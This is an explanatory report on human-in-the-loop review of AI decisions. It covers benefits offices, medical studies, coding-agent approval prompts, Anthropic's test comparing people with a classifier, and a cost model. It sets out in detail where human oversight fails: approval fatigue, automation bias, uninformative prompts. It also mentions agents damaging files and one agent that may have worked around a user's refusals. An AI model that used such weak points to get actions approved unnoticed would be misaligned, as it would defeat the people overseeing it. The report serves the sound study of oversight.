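# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI decisions: how it works, what it costs, where it is inflexible, and the collective alternatives

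## What human-in-the-loop review is and how it works

In human-in-the-loop review, an AI system proposes a decision, and the decision takes effect only after a person has acted on it. For example, a benefits agency's software drafts a ruling and an official signs it. A hospital's software marks a scan as suspicious and a radiologist decides whether to call the patient back. A coding assistant asks its user for approval before it deletes a file. The person who approves, changes or rejects the proposal is the reviewer, the point at which the proposal reaches them is the review step, and a decision that differs from the proposal is an override. Companies and public bodies widely recommend human-in-the-loop review, some laws require a version of it, and it has become a common answer to worries about machines making decisions.

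People also use the phrase much more loosely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define it as an approach in which people take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a typical definition, human input "at some level" of the process, and dismisses it as practically meaningless. That criticism seems fair, because under such a definition an engineer who set a threshold two years ago and has since left the company would count as the human in the loop.

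### Where a person can stand

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a sharper test, based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision can be made, the person is in the loop. If the system decides anyway, but the person could have stopped or changed the result, the person is on the loop.

Requiring a reviewer's approval and giving the reviewer a chance to object can look almost identical on a screen. A well-known scale of automation, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, treats the difference as a single step. At level 5, the computer acts only if the human approves, and at level 6, it acts unless the human objects within a limited time. But if the reviewer is away, every decision is blocked at level 5 and goes through at level 6.

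A person is in the loop if the system's decisions need their approval to take effect, however carefully they review them. A clerk who clicks "approve" all day without reading anything is fully in the loop, because no decision takes effect without the click. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study that adopts the distinction, concludes that this kind of approval step provides no oversight. Baum and Laux go further and reserve "oversight" for people on the loop who are prepared to monitor the system and able to step in.

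A person can also become involved after a decision has taken effect. An auditor who reads last week's logs can retune the system or order it retrained, which changes next week's decisions but not last week's. An appeal reopens a particular decision, usually because the person it hurt has complained. Review can be delayed and still count as live supervision if the reviewer can act before the decision affects anyone, as when an office holds back a whole day's decisions until someone has checked them.

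The people furthest from individual decisions are those who decide what the system is for and whether the organisation uses it at all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this being "over" the loop, and it identifies a weakness in each position. Approving every decision is the strongest control but also the slowest, and it becomes rubber-stamping as volume rises. People who monitor the system grow less vigilant over time. Those who see only aggregate performance learn late about harm to an individual. The work recommends using all three together, with people over the loop approving the system, others monitoring it in operation, and individual sign-off kept for decisions above some value or about vulnerable people.

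One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for rerouting, and can only adjust the sensitivity of the emergency brakes beforehand. So it makes little sense to ask whether a system has a human in the loop without specifying which decision.

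### Three origins

Some of the confusion about human-in-the-loop review comes from its history. Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, three lines of work that have since merged.

In the aviation line, the human is an operator who must prevent harm when the automation goes wrong. The early text cited in this line is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), although it is about automating industrial processes. Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, still relies on that passage in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and repeats her conclusion that the human monitor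 faces "an impossible task".

In work on weapons, the person's role is instead to authorise the use of force. Baum and Laux note that whether the human is in or on the loop bears directly on whether a use of force is lawful. The concern goes beyond accuracy, since someone could accept that a weapon picks its targets flawlessly and still insist that a human give the order.

In machine learning, the human's main role is to teach the system. In a method called active learning, the system selects the training examples it is least certain about, and a person labels them. The labels are used to improve the model and don't affect anyone's benefits or liberty at that point.

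With an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out many steps by itself, a single click can combine all three roles. The user who grants permission to run a command is supposed to catch errors, is authorising an action, and may be producing training data. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a possible feedback loop, which they have not measured. Many approval requests, most of them harmless, wear down the user's attention, which is known as approval fatigue. If developers then count a tired user's approvals as evidence of success, training can push the system towards plans that are easy to approve. This risk follows quite directly from using the same click to authorise an action and to train the system.

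### An application passes through a benefits office

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The reviewer needs a way to intervene, the information to judge the case, real freedom to decide differently from the system, and intentions that fit the role.

The United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays a benefit called Universal Credit. New claimants who cannot wait for the first payment can request an advance, up to the estimated amount of that payment. The department made 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official record published in December 2025, describes what happens to a request.

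A machine-learning model trained on the outcomes of past requests estimates, in real time, the probability that a new request is fraudulent. If the estimate is high, an employee reviews the request before the department pays any money. The department also sends a random control group of other requests for the same review. Some of the remaining requests go through automatically, so this is selective review, in which only some decisions reach a person. DWP states that a human always decides and that the model makes no automated decisions. That is true of refusals on this route, but a reviewer may never see a fraudulent request that scores low unless the random sample or another control picks it up.

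Unusually, the employee receives all the available and relevant information about the claim but no risk score, and is not told that a model referred it. The department does this to guard against bias. The reviewer therefore decides the case afresh, with no machine opinion to agree with. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite, with confidence scores and a plain-language summary of the system's reasoning on the reviewer's screen. Reviewers who see a score may defer to it (automation bias), but they cannot notice bad reasoning by the model if it is hidden from them.

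Nevada's unemployment agency chose to have a person review every appeal decision its AI system recommends. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) explains that software transcribes the appeal hearing, and a Google system compares the transcript with past cases and with state and federal law before recommending a decision. An official called a referee then checks it. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the system can produce a ruling in five minutes, and the referee's check adds 10 to 30 more. Without AI, the work takes from 10 minutes to several hours, so on the simplest appeals the check alone can take as long as the whole job did before. The contract requires staff to judge the system correct at least 90% of the time. At that minimum, a referee who signs ten drafts should expect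 one to be wrong, without any indication of which one. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents, but the agency says it has fixed these problems.

Reviewers also need time and authority. At DWP, the visible effect of review is delay, as flagged requests that an employee goes on to approve take a median of one day longer to pay than those approved automatically. The EDPS checklist focuses more on the reviewer's working conditions. It includes a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during review, a job description that states the power to override, and a right to halt the whole system without reprisal. Some of these conditions were missing in Polish employment offices, which used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers had formal power to change the result, but they also had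 heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

The British reviewer can approve or decline an advance. A claimant who is declined can still ask for another advance, and the underlying claim to Universal Credit is decided separately. Nevada's tool can recommend that the agency approve, deny or modify a claim, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*.

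Review also produces a record that can be used to check the model. Reviewers do not know which requests came from the model and which from the random sample, so the department can compare the two. DWP reports that the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as random selection. The comparison is useful, but it relies on reviewers' decisions, so it would not reveal a mistake that they make consistently. The yield is also small in absolute terms. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter to MPs in which the department's senior official put it at around 7,000 requests rejected after review over three years, saving less than £5 million. If the rate was steady, that is roughly one rejection for every 600 advances paid in 2024/25. The EDPS also recommends that organisations log and analyse every override and audit a fixed share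 of all decisions, such as 10%.

Finally, reviewers' decisions can feed back into the model. The department retrains the advances model on past outcomes when its performance drops significantly or when a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities between groups. To the extent that those outcomes include reviewers' refusals, retraining can build the reviewers' habits into the model. Staff can contribute more directly to another of the department's tools, which scans claimants' messages for signs of risk. They can add their own flag to a message for use in retraining, as PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) describes. A claimant refused at review can appeal in the ordinary way, but there is no special process for cases that the model picked out.

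### How much the reviewer can change

The British and Nevadan officials both make the final decision, but that can mean very different things. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tries to define the difference using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute in principle. It models human review as an oracle machine, a program *T* that can pause, ask an outside source *f* a question, and continue with the answer. The organisation designs *T*, and the reviewer serves as *f*. The reviewer's answers don't have to be right or even consistent, but the designer must be unable to work them out in advance, since otherwise the designer could have programmed them in.

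The key notion is a "real query", a question to the reviewer for which different answers leave different sets of possible results open. Being able to halt the machine without a result does not count. This distinction yields three types of set-up, which Chiodo and colleagues illustrate with a route planner.

- In trivial monitoring there are no real queries. The planner shows one route and the driver takes it or ignores it. The person can stop the result but has no part in shaping it.
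- In an endpoint action there is exactly one real query, at the very end, and the answer is the result. The planner shows several routes and the driver picks one. (In the mathematics this is a many-one reduction.)
- In an involved interaction there are several real queries, with no limit fixed beforehand. The driver says "I want to visit my sibling", the planner asks when, with whom and carrying what, and each answer shapes the next question. It may end up suggesting the train. (This is a Turing reduction.)

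Under these definitions, the British review step is an endpoint action because the employee's answer is the decision. Refusing an advance is a result for the claimant, not just a halt to the process. Nevada's review step is also an endpoint action if the referee can write a different ruling, but it is trivial monitoring if the referee can only sign or withhold a signature. Chiodo and colleagues class trivial monitoring as a form of human-on-the-loop, whereas Baum and Laux consider a person to be in the loop whenever their signature is compulsory. A buyer whose contract promises "a human in the loop" would therefore still have to ask what happens if the reviewer does nothing, and what the reviewer can do besides stop the process.

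The mathematics also has an acknowledged limit. Twenty yes-or-no questions, fixed in advance, are formally equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (about a million) options, even though a person can answer the questions but could not use the list.

Each type tends to fail in its own way. Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside pressures such as bad laws. They developed these groups from ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups, where developers repeatedly dismissed any non-technical problem as user error.

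Trivial monitoring is the most vulnerable to human failure, because a passive person gets tired, trusts the machine or lacks the courage to stop it. One example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes with nothing for the safety driver to do. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, then misclassified her for 4.1 seconds because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about human reaction time. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. Human error is only part of the explanation, because an attentive driver who relied on the warning would have had no time to react either.

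With an endpoint action, oversight depends on a single decision. If the screen is confusing or incomplete, or the request arrives late, the reviewer has no second chance and often no colleague to check the answer. Involved interaction spreads the risk over many small choices, which makes it harder to see. Biases accumulate across those choices, long sessions tire people, and reviewers may have to answer many questions whose answers barely affect the result. It also becomes hard to say afterwards whose contribution caused any harm.

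Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where it is possible, because each real query exposes a step of the machine's work and gives the person another chance to steer. Their argument is theoretical, and they ran no trial comparing the three types. Baum and Laux, however, argue that a person the process cannot run without is part of it, and may lose the distance that checking requires. They contrast a judge, who weighs a risk score alongside her own reading of the case, with a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an AI overlay and so could not have formed the same judgment without it. The surgeon is more involved but much less able to notice when the AI is wrong. Frequent interaction may well produce better decisions, but it is a poor substitute for an independent check, and an organisation that needs both probably needs a different person for each.

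### What people want from review

People want different things from a human reviewer. The most common hope is for fewer errors, although the EDPS warns that a system that often needs people to correct it should not be in use. Others want a named official to be answerable for the decision. The person affected may care most about a fair hearing, in which somebody listens to their circumstances before deciding. A process can provide some of these without the others. Nevada keeps a human at the hearing but has a machine write the first draft of the judgment. In the British department a human makes the judgment, and there is no hearing unless the claimant appeals. An organisation can also pursue these aims without relying on a lone reviewer. It can send fewer decisions to a person and have institutions approve and audit the system as a whole, or it can use a collective process, in which the public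 writes the system's rules, groups judge individual cases, or a community uses AI within its own way of deciding.

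## How well reviewers catch an AI's mistakes

Whether review reduces errors depends largely on the catch rate, the share of a system's mistakes that reviewers notice and stop. An office's ordinary records can show how often staff approve or override proposals, but they rarely reveal the catch rate. A reviewer who approves 97% of proposals could be careless, or could be working with a system that is right 97% of the time. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which proposals were wrong, so much of the useful evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted the mistakes themselves.

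### How checking fails

Mitchell and colleagues point out that people agree more readily with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it contributes to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into two kinds. An official makes an error of commission by refusing a valid claim because the software flagged it, despite having documents that show it is valid. A radiologist who misses a tumour because the software did not mark it makes an error of omission.

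Wrong suggestions from an AI can make reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being shown suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions did not come from a real product, and a clinic would probably not keep one that was wrong on 12 scans out of 40. It is hard to guess how a lower error rate would change the result, since radiologists would see fewer wrong suggestions but have more reason to believe each one.

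Deferring to the AI also has benefits, which makes the problem easy to overlook. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice raised the chance of a correct decision by a factor of ten (presumably the odds, since a probability has little room to grow that much). Wrong advice pushed accuracy well below what the professionals managed unaided. If the system is usually right, average accuracy can therefore rise even while reviewers miss most of its mistakes. Training does not reliably stop reviewers from deferring to wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested this in a randomised trial, and the review for psychologists reports that the physicians showed significant automation bias.

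Reviewers become less vigilant when an AI rarely makes mistakes, because most of their checks find nothing and they learn that checking is a poor use of time. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

They then ran a laboratory study in which 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automated checks fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, which broke a less obvious requirement without failing the checks. Although the instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, they fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out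 of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure made participants more alert, but apparently not for long. They caught half the silent defects (12 of 24) that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and the overall catch rate was about the same before a visible failure as after it, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Two thirds of the tasks in this study contained a defect, so participants had much more to keep them alert than a reviewer who encounters a defect in one task in a hundred.

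Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports a related effect from his own experiments. People came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate, and that reliance later made them worse at spotting even obvious errors. He adds that productivity targets and time pressure make it rational for an individual official to defer to the system, because time spent questioning it counts against the official.

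Reviewers who approve actions repeatedly start to do it out of habit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also face more approval prompts, but a survey of volunteers can't confirm that.

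Approval fatigue only partly explains why reviewers miss mistakes, because even attentive reviewers can miss the danger in some prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may stem more from pressure to deliver work than from trust in the agent. One interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit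 those refusals had set.

### Anthropic's comparison of people with a classifier

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, measured this kind of habitual approval in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which compares two ways of checking the actions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In the first, Claude Code asks the user's permission for each action. In the second, called "auto mode", a classifier (a separate automated check) examines the actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

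Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

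Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two blocked, and the rest of the breakdown follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The column for commands that the classifier allowed matters most to anyone hoping to use people to catch what the classifier misses. The testers caught six of the 116 commands it missed. Having them review the commands it allowed would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

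Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain all of that decline, since people who click quickly also get through more prompts, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. Testers who had seen few prompts already missed roughly five dangerous commands in six, so fatigue cannot be the main problem, and shorter shifts alone would not have made this review step reliable.

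Figures from ordinary use support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many are clicking by reflex. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The comparison shows that people object when they have an opinion about what is in front of them. But most commands are probably harmless, so approving nearly all of them could be correct, and users can dislike a plan that poses no danger. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

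Anthropic sells the product, and it published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The change took effect on August 14, 2026 for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October the company said it would extend the default to most Claude apps. In the same article, Anthropic advertises that business customers using auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), so it had commercial reasons to want this result. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, which probably made them less careful than a developer working on a live product. The article doesn't include a false-alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

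The company reports that among sessions from real work that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. I would put more weight on the experiment, because users in these sessions chose their own mode, and differences between the users or their tasks could account for part of the gap. A model also graded the harm.

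These weaknesses are unlikely to fully explain the gap between 14% and 89%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. There is a case for this advice, because such changes are rarer than routine commands and the developer has something to lose.

### Skills that reviewers stop using

The second half of Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation" is that operators lose skill over the years. The more the automated system does, the less they practise, and the less able they are to take over in the unusual cases it cannot handle. An AI's reviewer depends on the same skill, because they have to find what the system missed without its help.

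Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss at four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021. A wider trial there switched the AI on or off depending on the examination date, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 procedures each. Their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

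The study was observational, and busier doctors and a different mix of patients could provide quite a strong alternative explanation for the drop in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and the centres' total procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The researchers still found a drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The average number of growths found per examination also fell, but the decrease was not statistically significant.

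It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI left them less motivated and focused when they worked without it. The doctors had been in the profession for nearly 28 years on average, so a change in attention over three months seems more plausible than forgetting how to recognise a polyp. Either may affect a reviewer's work in a similar way, but attention should be easier to recover than lost expertise.

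### Where people add accuracy

A reviewer who catches few of an AI's mistakes may still be useful if the organisation's final decisions improve. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to human-in-the-loop review.

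The effect sizes here are Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, for which 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). On decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the loss was slightly larger (−0.27). Tasks that involved creating something showed a gain of 0.19, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

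The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One experiment in the collection used the same interface for different tasks. In classifying bird images, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

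This is the best evidence in favour of review. But reviewers improve accuracy most when they are better at the task than the system, which is when an organisation has least reason to use the system. Fewer tasks will fit that description as AI improves. Still, average accuracy does not show how harmful each error was. A reviewer who slightly lowers it could be worth having if they prevent occasional disasters, but that would have to be measured separately.

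Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23, which might have meant that the losses were fading. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, then examined a newer and almost entirely different set of studies, all on generative AI. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

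AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the data for the new analysis. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain errors. The results also vary widely between experiments. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, but other features of those studies could explain this, so the researchers treat it as a lead for future experiments. If those experiments confirm it, that would be a reason to give people the parts they do best instead of asking them to check everything.

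### Discrimination that review leaves in place

Lawmakers also expect human oversight to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this expectation in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues). The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game that measured whether they repaid a loan. They used the results to train two kinds of AI model to predict performance. The "fair" kind ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" kind took them into account and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

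In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair AI's grades and 477 saw the generic AI's. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers told those with an AI which kind it was, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

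The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they stopped favouring women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, their choices disadvantaged women and Italians. The warning evidently did not stop the AI's bias from affecting the final decisions.

These professionals often overrode the AI, though. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more money by following either AI completely. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that they showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, and its bias still affected their decisions, so frequent overrides are poor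 evidence that reviewers are catching mistakes.

Discrimination is also hard for an individual reviewer to see, because choosing one man over one woman may be defensible and the bias appears only across many such choices. The experiment used a simplified task, hiring someone to add up numbers, but a real recruiter comparing two applications has the same difficulty. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers from the experiment, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. They also said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regular monitoring of outcomes, which someone other than the individual reviewer would have to do.

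### Which remedies work

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's suggestion directly targets anchoring. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, meaning a step in the interface that makes people think before they can proceed. The British benefits department's practice of hiding its model's score follows the same logic. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises mixed evidence on such steps. They reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations did. But in a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, three forcing measures failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the reviewers most in need of help.

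Explanations have a weaker record of helping reviewers catch mistakes. In five studies with 731 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance on the AI only when checking its answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. An explanation that is long or hard to verify can make a wrong answer more convincing.

What reviewers have to do with information may matter more than how much of it they get. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental load, while doing both exercises may have been no help or even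 harmful. Yet participants thought the what-if exercise was more useful. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed users the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The studies used different tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that reviewers benefit from doing some of the work themselves. Both results are also a reason not to trust satisfaction surveys to show which safeguards work.

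Telling reviewers how their past decisions turned out is promising but less well tested. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative evidence of better results in studies that gave participants feedback on outcomes. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming study, the catch rate for silent defects rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants saw their first results. But every participant got that feedback, so practice could explain the improvement.

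An organisation can also plant known errors among the real proposals and see who notices, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. Anthropic's experiment used essentially this method, and it shows that planted errors can measure a catch rate that approval statistics don't reveal, though not that they make reviewers more careful. If the effect of a visible failure wears off as quickly as it seemed to in the programming study, an organisation would need to plant errors often, and each one takes attention that a real case might need.

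Rotation has the least evidence behind it. Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, to prevent fatigue and preserve skill, but they ran no trial. The Polish colonoscopy study wasn't designed to test rotation, but its result is discouraging. After the AI was introduced, doctors alternated fairly evenly, performing 734 examinations with it and 648 without, but their unaided detection rate still fell. The study had no comparison group that used AI every day, so it can't show whether alternating reduced the decline. Yuichi Mori, one of the study's researchers, told Scientific American that there is currently no established solution to the loss of skill.

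## What review costs in time, staff and attention

Steps that make reviewers more careful, such as having them decide before they see the AI's suggestion, usually slow each review. An organisation's budget shows only part of this burden, because some of it falls on applicants and reviewers.

### Who bears the costs

Suppose an AI system drafts 10,000 decisions a month for a benefits office, and a person spends ten minutes reviewing each one. The reviews would take about 1,667 hours a month. If each full-time reviewer has 150 hours a month for this work, the office needs just over 11 reviewers. Ten minutes may be optimistic. At 30 minutes each, the upper end for Nevada's referees, the same caseload would need about 33 reviewers.

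The office pays the reviewers, and applicants wait longer for decisions. Eleven reviewers can handle 9,900 decisions a month, slightly fewer than the office receives. If the caseload grows by a tenth and the staff does not, the queue lengthens by 1,100 decisions a month, and after six months a new application waits about 20 days for review. This delay also affects people whose draft decision was correct. Even a one-day delay, as in the British advances scheme, can matter to someone who cannot wait for a first payment.

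Training draws on the same staff hours. If each of the eleven reviewers spends 15 hours a year in training, the office loses 165 hours, enough to review about 1,000 decisions. It also loses the other work reviewers could have done, which may be a lot, since someone who can spot a bad ruling can usually write a good one. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that programs can check much of an agent's code automatically and errors surface quickly, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner. Benefits decisions are closer to legal work, so an office probably has to pay for more skilled human time per check than a software company does.

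Reviewers are under strain because they are answerable for work they cannot check properly. This strain is hard to measure, but the number of wrong decisions they sign gives an idea of its scale. If 2% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who handles 900 a month receives 18 wrong ones, and still signs nine of them after catching half. At the 14% catch rate that Anthropic measured among its testers, the reviewer would sign about 15 and may be blamed for each.

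Sometimes the person who creates the extra work is outside the organisation. Anyone with a coding agent can produce a plausible change to a software project in minutes and leave the project's maintainers to work out whether it is any good. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed people who review code changes, and most reported a higher volume since AI-written changes became common. Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were at least a minor issue for 60.7% of respondents, including 25.9% who called them a major problem.

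### When a review pays for itself

Whether these costs are worth paying depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that a decision is wrong, *c* the catch rate, *H* the harm that a wrong decision does, and *k* the cost of one review. On average, a review prevents harm worth *p* × *c* × *H*, so it pays when

*p* × *c* × *H* > *k*.

If a review costs 10 and an error does 1,000 worth of harm, in any currency, reviewers who catch half the errors prevent more harm than they cost once more than 2% of decisions are wrong. If they catch 14%, the error rate has to be above about 7%. At the benefits office, 2% of 10,000 monthly decisions is 200 errors, and reviewing every decision costs 100,000. Catching half the errors prevents 100,000 worth of harm, which only matches the cost, and catching 14% prevents 28,000.

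Reviewers also change decisions that were right, as the recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment did when they overrode a fair AI to suit their own preferences. Let *w* be the chance that a reviewer spoils a correct decision and *D* the harm this does. The rule then becomes

*p* × *c* × *H* > *k* + (1 − *p*) × *w* × *D*.

Even a small *w* has a large effect, because most decisions are correct and a reviewer could wrongly change any of them. Suppose reviewers wrongly change 1% of correct decisions, and each such change does as much harm as an ordinary error. This adds nearly 10 to the cost of every review and roughly doubles the break-even point in the first two cases below. The last row uses about the catch rate that Anthropic's testers achieved after 50 or more permission prompts.

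| Catch rate | Review pays above this error rate | The same, with 1% wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 4% |
| 14% | 7% | 13% |
| 5% | 20% | 33% |

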